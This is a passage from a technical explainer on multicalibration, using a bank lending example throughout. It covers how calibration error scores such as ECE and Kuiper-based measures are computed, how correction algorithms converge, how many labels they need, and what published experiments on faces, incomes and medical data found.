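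In a third setting, the auditor has data only on people with label 1, including a confidence for each person that equals p*(x). Every type of person who can have label 0 must appear among them. The error is then π times the average of c(x)w(f(x))(1 − f(x)/p*(x)) over these people. For A's urban borrowers it is 0.5 · 0.4 · (1 − 0.9/0.8), which is again −0.025.

Futami and Ishida tested the estimates with six kinds of predictor on four data sets, which cover income, credit defaults, mortgages and medical care. They compared the results with estimates from ordinary labels. The two agreed well when the data consisted of positive and unlabeled cases or of two unlabeled files. Several estimates deviated more in the setting with confidences, probably because the confidences came from a separate model that made its own errors.

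All three methods handle only yes/no labels and depend on proportions that the auditor must know or estimate. If the bank believes 55 percent of its borrowers repay when the true figure is 50 percent, the first method gives 0.55 · 0.4 − 0.225 = −0.005 for A's urban borrowers. The estimated gap is then 0.02 instead of the true 0.1, so a predictor that should fail at a tolerance of 0.05 appears to pass on this category.

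## Scores that measure the distance from multicalibration

Developers who compare two predictors, or follow one over several years, usually want a single number for how far a predictor is from multicalibration. Gopalan and Hu list four properties they want in a measure of calibration error. Predictions with a small error should be safe to act on. Auditors should be able to estimate the error from a reasonable number of labels. A tiny change in the predictions should not change the error much. The measure should also work when there are more than two possible labels. No known measure has all four properties, even for a single population. With many groups, the score also has to combine their errors, usually by taking the largest, which makes noise a much bigger problem.

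### Expected calibration error

The most popular measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute the usual binned version for a group S, sort its members into intervals by their predictions and take

ECE(S) = Σ_v (n_v / n_S) · |average prediction − average label|,

where n_v is the number of labels in interval v and n_S the number in the whole group. The score for C is the largest ECE(S) of any group. Each gap counts by its share of the group, whereas the summed error defined earlier uses its share of the population. With unlimited labels and narrow intervals, the offsetting predictor has an ECE of 0.1 on A, B and the urban group and 0 on the rural group, so its score is 0.1.

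With few labels, the ECE of a good predictor comes out too high for the same reason as the error measured in the simulations: noise in either direction counts as error. In a perfectly calibrated category with 40 labels and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.079. The absolute value of a normally distributed error averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, so the average gap is

0.8 · 0.079 ≈ 0.063.

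Adding categories of the same size doesn't lower a perfect predictor's measured ECE, because the ECE averages the gaps across categories. Lowering it to 0.01 takes about 1,600 labels per category. Noise inflates real errors much less. If the true gap is 0.1, the measured gap averages about 0.107, so a perfect predictor and a clearly flawed one look more alike than they are.

Taking the maximum over many small groups makes this worse. Suppose a perfect predictor gives 0.5 to everyone in 1,000 separate groups of ten people. The chance that all ten people in a group have the same label is 2 in 1,024, and the group then has a gap of 0.5, the largest possible. At least one of the 1,000 groups will have this gap about 86 percent of the time.

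Wider intervals contain more labels, but real errors within them can cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be above or below the true error, and that the best number of intervals grows with the sample size.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid intervals and the upward bias. They use part of the labels to fit a function g that corrects the predictions. On the remaining labels, they average

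sign(g(f(x)) − f(x)) · (y − f(x)).

The expected contribution of a prediction is the size of the gap if g moves it in the right direction, and negative if g moves it in the wrong one. On average, the estimate therefore can't exceed the true error, and a perfect predictor scores zero. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. Their method measures one population at a time, and taking the largest of many such estimates would bring back an upward bias.

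### Small changes, large jumps

Changing the bank's constant prediction of 0.5 by a millionth raised the average gap at exact values from 0 to 0.2. Grouping predictions into intervals only partly solves this problem. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two equally common types of people. One type always has label 0 and a prediction just below 0.5, while the other always has label 1 and a prediction just above 0.5. With 11 equal intervals, both predictions fall in the middle one, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With 10, the boundary at 0.5 separates the predictions, so the errors no longer cancel and the ECE is almost 0.5.

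*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) partly defends the exact-value version. On a finite data set, this version jumps only at predictors that give exactly the same value to several different inputs, which are a vanishingly small share of all possible predictors. But such predictors are common in this field, because many multicalibration methods round predictions to a short list of values.

### A score based on running totals

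Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, replace the intervals with running totals. The authors, who work at Meta, start with a separate calculation for each group:

1. Sort the group's n members from the lowest prediction to the highest.
2. For each j, add up the differences between label and prediction for the first j people and divide by n. This gives the cumulative difference C_j = (1/n) · Σ_{i≤j} (y_i − f(x_i)), with C_0 = 0.
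3. Take the range, D = max C_j − min C_j.

D is the Kuiper statistic, named after the author of a classical test from 1962. Four borrowers are enough to show how it works.

| Prediction | Label | Difference | Running total | C_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The range is 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. It comes from the two borrowers in the middle, whose differences add up to 1.0, or 0.25 after dividing by 4. In general, D is the largest total error over any unbroken run of predictions, divided by the size of the group. D covers every interval, so nobody has to choose a width.

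If the predictions are right, each label has variance f(x)(1 − f(x)), and the noise level of the group is

σ = √(Σ f(x_i)(1 − f(x_i))) / n.

For the four borrowers, σ is √0.8 / 4 ≈ 0.22. A perfect predictor's D averages at most about 1.6σ, which is 0.36 here, so the observed 0.25 is not evidence of miscalibration.

The score for the whole collection is

M = max_S D_S · σ_all / σ_S,

where the maximum includes the whole population and σ_all is the population's noise level. Dividing by σ_S expresses each group's error in units of its own noise. Multiplying by σ_all converts the result back to the scale of D for the whole population.

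The next table applies this to the offsetting predictor. It assumes 800 labels that match the true averages exactly, and it counts together all borrowers who have the same prediction.

| Group | D | σ | D · σ_all / σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.025 | 0.0154 | 0.025 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.0194 | 0.040 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0240 | 0.032 |
| Urban | 0.05 | 0.0206 | 0.037 |
| Rural | 0 | 0.0229 | 0 |

M is therefore 0.040, and community A has the strongest evidence of error, with a D 2.6 times its noise level. With ten times as many labels, M would still be 0.040, but the ratio would rise to 8.2. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the absolute number to judge whether an error is large and the ratio to judge whether there is evidence of any error.

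They also connect the ratio to a definition of multicalibration. The largest ratio over all groups is at most α√n, where n is now the size of the whole data set, exactly when

|E[c_S(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α · √(E[c_S(x) · f(x)(1 − f(x))])

for every group S and every function w that is 1 on an interval of predictions and 0 elsewhere. The averages here are over the data set. For the bank, the smallest α that works is 2.58/√800 ≈ 0.09.

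This treats small groups less strictly than a relative tolerance and more strictly than an absolute one. When a group's predictions resemble everyone else's, σ_all/σ_S is about the square root of its share of the population. In the earlier example, where predictions are 0.3 too low for 2 percent of the population, the group's error therefore counts as 0.3 · √0.02 ≈ 0.042, compared with 0.006 under an absolute tolerance. An error of 0.05 across the whole population would still hide the group's error. Guy and colleagues accept this because they expect users to fix the largest problems first.

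### What the noise correction changes

To test the score, Guy and colleagues automatically generated up to 1,000 groups. They started with everyone, then repeatedly picked a random column of the data and kept only the people below its median or only those at or above it. Each group had at least ten people. One task used 2019 census survey data on 10,680 households in Orange County, California, to predict whether a household had a tablet computer. They compared a standard tree-based model with two versions corrected on the whole population, one using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's predictions, and the other using isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases.

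| | Original model | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| D for everyone | 0.041 | 0.260 | 0.014 |
| M | 0.072 | 0.300 | 0.039 |
| Largest D, no noise correction | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average D from noise alone in that group | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Platt scaling made the predictions much worse here and more than quadrupled M, but the uncorrected score rose by only 14 percent because it mostly reflects noise in tiny groups. On a larger sample of 134,094 households from all of California, the uncorrected score (the largest D) rose from 0.41 to 0.53 even though isotonic regression reduced M from 0.057 to 0.017. Guy and colleagues call the uncorrected score "completely useless". It was large in all 72 combinations of models, corrections and prediction tasks they tried, and seldom more than a few times what noise alone would produce.

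M can also reveal errors that a check of the whole population misses. In Orange County, D for everyone after isotonic regression was 0.0138, slightly below the 0.0144 expected from a perfect predictor, but the worst group's D was 4.5 times its noise level. A perfect predictor's ratio would average 1.6 for a single group, but 4.5 is the largest of up to 1,000 ratios, and the correction for group size doesn't allow for the number of groups. With 1,000 separate groups of reasonable size, a perfect predictor's largest ratio would typically be about 3.8. These groups overlap, which lowers that figure, so 4.5 is still evidence of an error, though weaker than the comparison with 1.6 suggests.

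The Kuiper statistic also understates errors that alternate in direction. Suppose people are spread evenly over ten intervals, and the predictions are 0.1 too high in one interval, 0.1 too low in the next, and so on. The ECE is 0.1, but D is 0.01, because errors cancel in any run of predictions longer than one interval.

### How far the predictions would have to move

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* proposes measuring the smallest average change, E|f(x) − g(x)|, that turns f into a perfectly calibrated predictor g. This is the distance from calibration. If the bank changes its constant prediction by at most a millionth, the new predictor is at most a millionth away from calibration, so the distance doesn't jump. The distance is never larger than the exact ECE, so a small ECE guarantees that a calibrated predictor is close by. However, the distance can be small even when the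 ECE is large.

Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, extend this idea to groups in two ways:

- **Worst-group distance:** for each group, multiply its own distance from calibration by its share of the population, then take the largest result.
- **Distance to multicalibration:** find the smallest average change that gives a predictor perfectly calibrated on every group at once.

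The worst-group distance allows a different correction for each group, even when a person belongs to several. This matters in an example from their paper, where three equally common types of borrower have true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + α. C contains two groups, one made up of types 1 and 2 and the other of types 2 and 3. The predictor gives everyone 0.5.

Let α = 0.03. The true average for types 1 and 2 is 0.5, so the predictor is calibrated on that group. The true average for types 2 and 3 is 0.515, and raising both predictions by 0.015 would calibrate the predictor on that group. Types 2 and 3 make up two thirds of the population, so the worst-group distance is 2/3 × 0.015 = 0.01.

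But type 2 can't receive both 0.5 and 0.515. The only other way to be calibrated on either group is to give each type its true probability. The true probabilities are therefore the only multicalibrated predictor, and the distance to it is

(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.31.

A method that lowers the worst-group distance in small steps would get stuck. It could reach predictions of 0.5, 0.5075 and 0.515, where the worst-group distance is 0.0025. No nearby predictor does better, and improving further requires a jump to roughly the true probabilities. Derhake and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the guarantees of existing correction algorithms, which limit the final error, not how far the predictions move. The error is also small, as the worst-group distance indicates, since the constant predictor already passes with a tolerance of 0.015. The distance is misleading only if it is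 read as the amount of change needed to remove the error completely.

### Why no finite sample is enough

The distance to multicalibration measures that amount directly, but auditors can't estimate it. If α is 0 in the example, both groups have a true average of 0.5, so the constant predictor is multicalibrated and its distance is 0. For any α above 0, however small, the distance is more than 0.3. To estimate the distance, an auditor would have to find out whether the true probability for type 3 is exactly 0.8.

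Suppose α is either 0 or 0.0001, with equal probability, and the auditor has 1,000 labels. The two cases produce such similar data that no test can identify the right one more than 52 percent of the time. More labels would make it easier to tell 0.0001 from 0, but for any number of labels there is a smaller positive α that no test can reliably tell from 0.

Similar examples exist when C also contains the whole population and the complement of every group, and when there are arbitrarily many types of people. Derhake and colleagues find the same obstacle for distances to low-degree multicalibration and to calibrated multiaccuracy. Earlier, *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) defined distances to multicalibration for forecasters who predict one case at a time. In that setting, it may be impossible even to achieve a small distance.

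### Two replacements that turn out to be the same

Derhake and colleagues want a score that has no such traps for small-step methods and that changes only slightly when p* changes slightly. Their continuized distance is the largest distance to multicalibration over all possible truths within a small distance ε of p*, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. This removes the sudden drop at α = 0.

Their intersection distance is the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on every group in C and on every intersection of those groups. In the example, type 2 is the intersection of the two groups, so its prediction must be 0.2. The predictions for the other two types must then also be correct.

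| | α = 0 | α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group distance | 0 | 0.01 |
| Distance to multicalibration | 0 | 0.31 |
| Continuized distance | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Intersection distance | 0.3 | 0.31 |

The last two rows agree because, as Derhake and colleagues prove, the continuized and intersection distances are always equal if every person belongs to at least one group. People who belong to exactly the same groups form a cell, and either distance is the average of the cells' distances from calibration, weighted by their shares of the population. If the true probabilities change by some amount on average, the distance changes by at most that amount.

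The intersection distance is stricter than multicalibration on C. In an earlier example, a constant prediction of 0.5 was exactly multicalibrated on A, B, urban and rural borrowers but off by 0.2 in every cell, so its intersection distance is 0.2. Derhake and colleagues treat such cases as exceptions, because the group averages have to match exactly and almost any change in p* breaks the match. An auditor who cares only about the groups in C may still not want to fail this predictor.

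The number of cells can also be enormous, since 40 yes/no attributes can divide a population into 2⁴⁰ cells, about a trillion. Suppose the predictor gives everyone 0.5. If every true probability is 0.5, the distance is 0. If the true probability is 1 in half of the cells and 0 in the other half, the distance is 0.5. As with canonical calibration for many labels, the data look the same in both cases until the sample contains a repeat, which here means two people from the same cell. A random sample of 100,000 people has less than a 1 percent chance of including such a pair.

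The distance can be estimated when there are a few large cells, but the guarantee is loose. Even with a single cell, an estimate of 0.01 means only that the true distance is below roughly 0.4.

The worst-group error and the distance can also differ greatly for multiaccuracy. Derhake and colleagues construct cases in which cutting the worst-group error to a sixth requires a change that grows exponentially with the number of groups. An auditor who knew the true average of every group could compute the distance to multiaccuracy exactly with a linear program. It is an open question whether auditors can estimate this distance efficiently from labels.

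### Kernel scores

All the scores so far start from a list of groups. *Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarity function instead. It begins with integral probability metrics, which measure the difference between two distributions as the largest gap between the averages of any function in a chosen class. Multiaccuracy limits this gap between real labels and labels drawn from the predictor, much as outcome indistinguishability does. Multicalibration requires one such limit for each predicted value.

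The similarity function, or kernel, k(x, x′) is near 1 for people with similar data and near 0 for people who have little in common. It determines an infinite class of smooth functions, and the member of this class that correlates most with the predictor's errors has a simple formula. Up to a constant, its value at x is the average of

(y − f(X)) · k(x, X)

over people X with label y. Long and colleagues call this the witness function. It is high where similar people have labels above their predictions. The kernel multiaccuracy error is the absolute value of the average product of the witness function and y − f(X), once the witness function has been scaled to a standard size. In practice, one set of labels determines the witness function and a fresh set measures the error.

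For the bank, suppose the kernel is 1 within a cell, r for two cells that differ in either community or residence, and r² for two that differ in both. The offsetting predictor's score is then 0.05(1 − r), which is positive for any r below 1, even though the predictor is exactly multiaccurate on A, B, urban and rural borrowers. The score can therefore detect errors at intersections that nobody listed. But it is 0.025 for r = 0.5 and 0.005 for r = 0.9, so its size is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel. It also measures only multiaccuracy, and Long and colleagues give no guarantee for multicalibration.

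### Choosing a score

The same predictor can have very different scores. The following values are for the offsetting predictor, with no sampling noise and with x limited to community and residence.

| Score | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest binned ECE | 0.1 | Average gap at each predicted value in the worst group |
| Kuiper-based M | 0.040 | Largest error over any run of predictions, adjusted for noise |
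| Worst-group distance | 0.05 | Change needed if one group could be corrected alone, times its share |
| Intersection distance | 0.1 | Average change needed to be calibrated in every cell |
| Kernel error, r = 0.5 | 0.025 | Correlation of errors with the witness function |

Binned ECE is the easiest score to explain to a loan officer. A value of 0.1 for community A means that predictions there differ from repayment rates by 0.1 on average. Berta and colleagues list its statistical defects but still call the underlying quantity "directly interpretable". For a few large groups, an auditor can manage those defects by fixing the intervals in advance, publishing the number of labels in each category, and reporting the ECE that a perfect predictor would get on the same sample.

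If a perfect predictor would score almost as high as the real one, as happens with hundreds of small groups, M is a better choice than this score. The intersection distance is useful for measuring how much a correction would change people's predictions when there are only a few cells. The kernel error is useful when auditors suspect a problem but don't know which group it affects.

Convenience also affects which score researchers report. Tax and colleagues criticize ECE because it depends on the choice of intervals, and they use Kuiper-based scores in their benchmark tests. But for models running at Meta, they report ECE wherever the production system had not recorded the Kuiper statistic.

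## Correcting a predictor that fails

An audit that finds a violation yields a set of people and an estimate of how far off their predictions are on average. The simplest correction moves those predictions by that amount. This can create violations in other groups that overlap with the set, so the audit has to be repeated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this process ends and bounded the number of corrections it takes.

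### Shift, clip and repeat

Trevisan and colleagues' algorithm for multiaccuracy starts from any predictor, such as 0.5 for everyone, and repeats three steps:

1. Find a group S in C whose average prediction differs from its average label by more than the tolerance.
2. Add the difference to the prediction of every member of S.
3. Replace any prediction below 0 with 0 and any prediction above 1 with 1.

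The procedure stops when no group fails. The next table shows the results of running it on the bank's constant predictor, with A, B, urban and rural as the groups and enough labels to know every average exactly. The last column assumes that everyone in a cell has the same true probability.

| Correction | A, urban | A, rural | B, urban | B, rural | Average squared distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
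| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A: +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| B: −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Urban: +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Rural: −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The offsetting predictor would get no correction, since its averages on these four groups are already right. The algorithm for multicalibration does correct it, because it searches for a category that fails and shifts the predictions only for people in that category. With α = 0.05 and intervals of width 0.1, the algorithm makes four corrections.

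| Category | Old prediction | New prediction | Average squared distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.01 |
| A, predictions from 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0075 |
| A, predictions from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| B, predictions from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0025 |
| B, predictions from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

One correction can partly undo another. Suppose the bank wants only multiaccuracy, but adds the A-urban cell to the four groups and sets α = 0.04. The algorithm lowers the cell's prediction from 0.9 to 0.8. The average predictions for A and for urban borrowers are then both 0.05 too low. Raising every prediction in A by 0.05 corrects A's average, but it also raises the A-urban cell's prediction to 0.85, so the cell fails again. It isn't obvious that these corrections ever end.

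### Why the cycle ends

The process settles down because every correction brings the predictor closer to p*. If the predictions on a set T are too low by g on average, adding g to each of them lowers the average squared distance from p* over T by exactly g². That distance is the square of the average error, g², plus the variance of the errors, and the correction removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The distance over the whole population falls by g² times T's share. Clipping the predictions to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the distance, since p* lies in that range. In the example that went back and forth, the distance falls from 0.01 to 0.0075 and then to 0.00625.

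For multiaccuracy, each correction has a gap above α and affects at least a share γ of the population, so it lowers the distance by more than α²γ. A predictor that starts at 0.5 has an average squared distance of at most ¼. The algorithm therefore makes fewer than

1/(4α²γ)

corrections. For multicalibration, the smallest category that counts has a share of αλγ, and the bound becomes

1/(4α³λγ).

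With α, λ and γ all equal to 0.1, the two bounds are 250 and 25,000. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated gaps, which changes the constants but not the orders 1/(α²γ) and 1/(α³λγ). The bound is lower for a predictor that starts closer to the true probabilities. The offsetting predictor starts at a distance of 0.01, and each correction at α = 0.05 affects at least a quarter of the borrowers, so it needs at most 16 corrections.

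Neither bound depends on the number of groups in C or on how complicated p* is, so the size of the corrected predictor does not depend on them either. The corrected predictor consists of the original and a list of instructions of the form "if x is in S and the current prediction is in this interval, add this number", which the software runs through in order for each new person. If a circuit of size s can check membership in each group, a circuit of size about s/(α⁴γ) can compute a multicalibrated predictor, even if p* is too complex to write down.

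The time to find the violations does depend on the number of groups, unless a weak agnostic learner can do the search, as in an audit. Even if the learner returns a function h outside C, moving the predictions a small step against h reduces their distance from p*, so the same argument applies.

### Why the same labels can mislead

So far the algorithm has used exact averages. With a finite sample it has to estimate them, which is easier for multiaccuracy than for multicalibration. The average label in community A does not depend on the current predictions, so the algorithm needs only one estimate per group, and a union bound limits the error of all the estimates at once. About ln|C|/(α²γ) labels are enough, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms.

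Categories, by contrast, change with the predictions. Suppose everyone has a true repayment probability of 0.5, and 28 of the 40 sampled members of some group happen to repay. The algorithm raises their prediction to 0.7. When it next checks the people with prediction 0.7, it finds that 70 percent of them repaid and makes no further change. But their prediction is 0.7 only because unusually many of them repaid. In a fresh sample of 40 from the same group, about half would repay.

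Collecting a fresh sample for each correction solves the problem but requires much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one sample and restrict the algorithm's access to it. The algorithm submits a category and the current average prediction for it. If that prediction is close to the category's average label, the algorithm learns only that it is close enough. Otherwise it receives an estimate of the average label with random noise added. The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a set of techniques that keep any one person's data from noticeably affecting the answers. Because each label has so little effect, the algorithm can't fit the accidents of the sample, and a guarantee for the whole population follows from earlier theorems.

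If α, λ and γ are all 0.1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, using fresh samples would take about 10 billion labels, while the private method takes about 10 million. If the categories had been known in advance, 100,000 labels would have been enough.

Practical versions tend to take simpler precautions. The general algorithm in *Multicalibration Boosting*, for example, fits possible corrections on one part of the data, then uses a separate part to pick the worst violation and decide when to stop.

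### How many labels learning takes

The 2018 bound for multicalibration, with λ = α, is about

ln|C| / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2))

labels. It left open how much of this cost comes from the problem and how much from the method. In 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* settled the dependence on the summed error ε. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Task | Labels | For ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
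| Calibration over the whole population | ε⁻² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, number of groups may grow with 1/ε | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration by the 2018 algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 1.28 billion |

The last row is less favorable because it comes from converting a limit on each category to a limit on the sum. Each of the other two rows is both an upper and a lower limit.

Ordinary calibration takes few labels because predicting the average label for everyone achieves it, and estimating that average to within ε takes about ε⁻² labels. A fixed number of groups doesn't change the exponent. With k groups, people who belong to exactly the same groups form at most 2^k cells, and the learner can predict the average label in each. The extra factor of 2^k doesn't depend on ε, but it is about a million for 20 groups.

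The exponent rises to 3 when the groups prevent the learner from giving different kinds of people the same prediction. The proof uses roughly 1/ε types of people, with true probabilities that increase from one type to the next. It then constructs a small collection of groups such that any predictor with a low multicalibration error on them must be accurate for nearly all types. By a rough count, estimating each of the 1/ε probabilities takes about ε⁻² labels, so estimating all of them takes about ε⁻³. The number of groups grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, so even a modest collection can make this many labels necessary.

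The matching algorithm produces a randomized predictor, which could give the same patient different scores on different days. Noarov and Roth showed that a deterministic predictor can do as well, with about ε⁻³ + ε⁻² ln|C| labels. For a million groups and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 13,500 labels. But both algorithms go through the groups one by one, so they are too slow when C contains, say, all small decision trees.

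Okoroafor studies a learner that, like the auditor earlier, reaches the groups only through an optimization oracle instead of going through a list of them. The paper's algorithm then needs about d/ε³ labels, where d is again the VC dimension of C. With unlimited computing power, ε⁻³ + d/ε² labels are enough. For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, that is 3.2 million labels with the oracle and 168,000 with unlimited computing power. When d lies between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε, no learner that makes a polynomial number of calls to the oracle can do substantially better than d/ε³.

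Earlier algorithms of this kind needed ε⁻⁷ or more labels, so this one needs far fewer. It still takes a lot of computation, with a bound of about d/ε⁶ oracle calls, or 26 billion in this example. The proof of the lower limit uses classes with hidden parameters that the learner can discover only by querying the oracle. The limit may not apply to a class with a known description, such as decision trees of a given depth, because a learner might find a shortcut.

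### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Many fairness constraints make a predictor less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration need not. For any existing predictor h, there is a predictor f that is α-multicalibrated on C and satisfies

E[(f(x) − p*(x))²] < E[(h(x) − p*(x))²] + 6α.

The proof has to add the categories of h to C, meaning the sets of people whose predictions under h fall in the same interval. For example, if C contains only the whole population, the constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on it, but its squared distance from p* is 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the offsetting predictor. The constant prediction is no longer calibrated once C also contains the people to whom the offsetting predictor gives 0.9, because 80 percent of them repay.

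With exact calibration on the categories of h, and h constant on each, Pythagoras' theorem gives

E[(h − p*)²] = E[(h − f)²] + E[(f − p*)²].

The more the correction changes the predictions, the more accurate they become. It changes the offsetting predictor's predictions by 0.1 in every cell, a squared change of 0.01, and reduces their squared distance from p* by 0.01.

With a positive tolerance α, the guarantee is weak. At α = 0.05 it allows the squared distance to p* to grow by up to 0.3, while even a constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared distance of at most 0.25. Limiting the increase to 0.01 requires α below 0.0017, and the 2018 bound then requires more labels than anyone could collect. The stopping argument is more reassuring because it shows that every correction reduces the squared distance, provided the algorithm starts from the existing predictor and estimates the gaps well. Only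 the final rounding can then increase it, by at most half the interval width.

Both arguments are about squared distance, and a correction that reduces it can still make decisions worse. Suppose a bank lends to people whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.5. Half of a group has a true probability of 0.6 and a prediction of 0.55, and the other half has a true probability of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.45. The average prediction is 0.15 too high. Lowering every prediction by 0.15 gives 0.40 and 0.30, and reduces the mean squared distance from 0.0625 to 0.04. But the bank now rejects the first half too, and the share of right decisions falls from 75 to 65 percent. Multicalibration with intervals of width 0.1 would avoid this, because it would correct the two halves separately.

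### Correcting classifiers for faces, incomes and diseases

Kim and colleagues designed their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, with this danger in mind. It looks for errors in three groups: all people, those the original classifier scored above 1/2, and those it scored below 1/2. In each round, a simple model such as a small decision tree is trained to predict the errors f(x) − y. The algorithm then lowers f(x) where the predicted error is positive and raises it where the predicted error is negative. It needs the original classifier's outputs but not its code.

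They also prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee. If the rounds of correction check a group S that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and α is at most βγ, then the corrected classifier's error rate on S is at most three times the original classifier's error rate on S, plus 4β.

Their main experiment used a neural network that predicted a person's sex from a photograph. They trained it on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities and corrected it with two other collections of faces, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a was 79 percent male. PPB was much more balanced by sex and skin color, but had only 855 pictures for the correction and 415 for the test. The correcting model was not given anyone's race or sex. As a baseline, they retrained the last two layers of the network on the same pictures. The table gives error rates in percent.

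| | Original | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| LFW+a, Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| PPB, women | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| PPB, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

The groups with the highest error rates improved most, although nobody had specified those groups to the algorithm. But the error rate for men more than quadrupled in both collections. The name "do no harm" overstates the guarantee, which allows errors to triple and then adds a margin. On LFW+a, the paper reports that correction reduced the overall error from 5.4 percent to 4.1, but its figures for women and men imply 4.9. Retraining did better overall, at 3.8 percent. The correction did better than retraining when there were very few pictures to learn from, and it also works for customers who can't retrain the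 model because they only have access to its outputs.

One test used census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A correction based on 3,017 people cut the overall error from 19.3 to 14.7 percent, and the error fell for men and women and for Black and white people. Training a separate network for each combination of race and sex on the same 3,017 people gave an overall error of 19.7 percent. Another test used health records from the UK Biobank and an invented disease whose causes differed by age and sex. The correction cut the error for older women, the group with the highest error, from 36.8 to 26.5 percent, and no group's error rose.

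These experiments measured how often the classifiers were wrong, which is what most users care about, rather than their multiaccuracy error. They also started with models that had obvious weaknesses.

### Models that are already calibrated

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked how much correction helps when the starting model is good, in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets (five tabular, two text and two image), each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They tested the 2018 algorithm and a family of newer ones that treat the task as a two-player game. They compared these with no correction and with standard methods, such as isotonic regression, that calibrate only over the whole population.

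The next table gives each algorithm's largest ECE on any group in a survey of about 11,000 people's medical visits. Each algorithm uses the settings that did best on separate validation data.

| Starting model | No correction | 2018 algorithm | Newer algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.114 | 0.109 |
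| Support vector machine | 0.376 | 0.122 | 0.156 | 0.231 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.544 | 0.122 | 0.156 | 0.128 |

The neural network and the logistic regression gained little or nothing. Some of their remaining error of about 0.1 is probably noise, since ECE tends to be too high in small groups. The other two models, which are known for poor calibration, improved greatly. For naive Bayes, though, isotonic regression, which doesn't use groups, did almost as well as the 2018 algorithm. The 2018 algorithm's results are identical for every starting model, so in this table it seems to have replaced the models more than corrected them. Its accuracy was always 83.5 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for the uncorrected neural network.

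The pattern was similar on the other tabular datasets except a set of mortgage applications, where correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.05. For neural networks, accuracy on that set also fell by about two percentage points. The theorem doesn't rule out such a loss, because it only compares a predictor before and after correction. A neural network usually fits its training data so closely that no violations are visible there, so developers must hold back some labeled data for the correction, which leaves the network less data to learn from.

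Ordinary training may give good results without correction. Like the regression that gave the bank a multiaccurate predictor, a flexible model that minimizes its loss well leaves few simple patterns in its errors. But a model with high overall accuracy can still have such patterns. In simulations for *Multicalibration Boosting*, random forests often had a lower squared error than linear models but larger average errors within groups defined by sex and ethnicity.

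Correction was more useful for images and text. The 2018 algorithm lowered the worst group's calibration error, measured by a smoothed version of ECE, in five of six experiments. The error fell most, from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model that detects cancer in images of tissue. For a model that detects toxic online comments, the algorithm lowered the error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such standard methods first, because these methods are fast and have no settings to tune. Finding settings that worked for the multicalibration algorithms took hours, and many settings made no improvement.

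Calibration can also help users judge how far to trust a language model's answers. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to score how likely an answer is to be a hallucination, or made-up statement. Text has no columns for age or income, so they formed groups from clusters of similar text or from notes that a language model wrote about each case, as *Multicalibration Boosting* describes. According to Hansen and colleagues, Detommaso's team also had trouble with the standard algorithm and added early stopping and intervals that adapt to the data.

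### Correction at Meta

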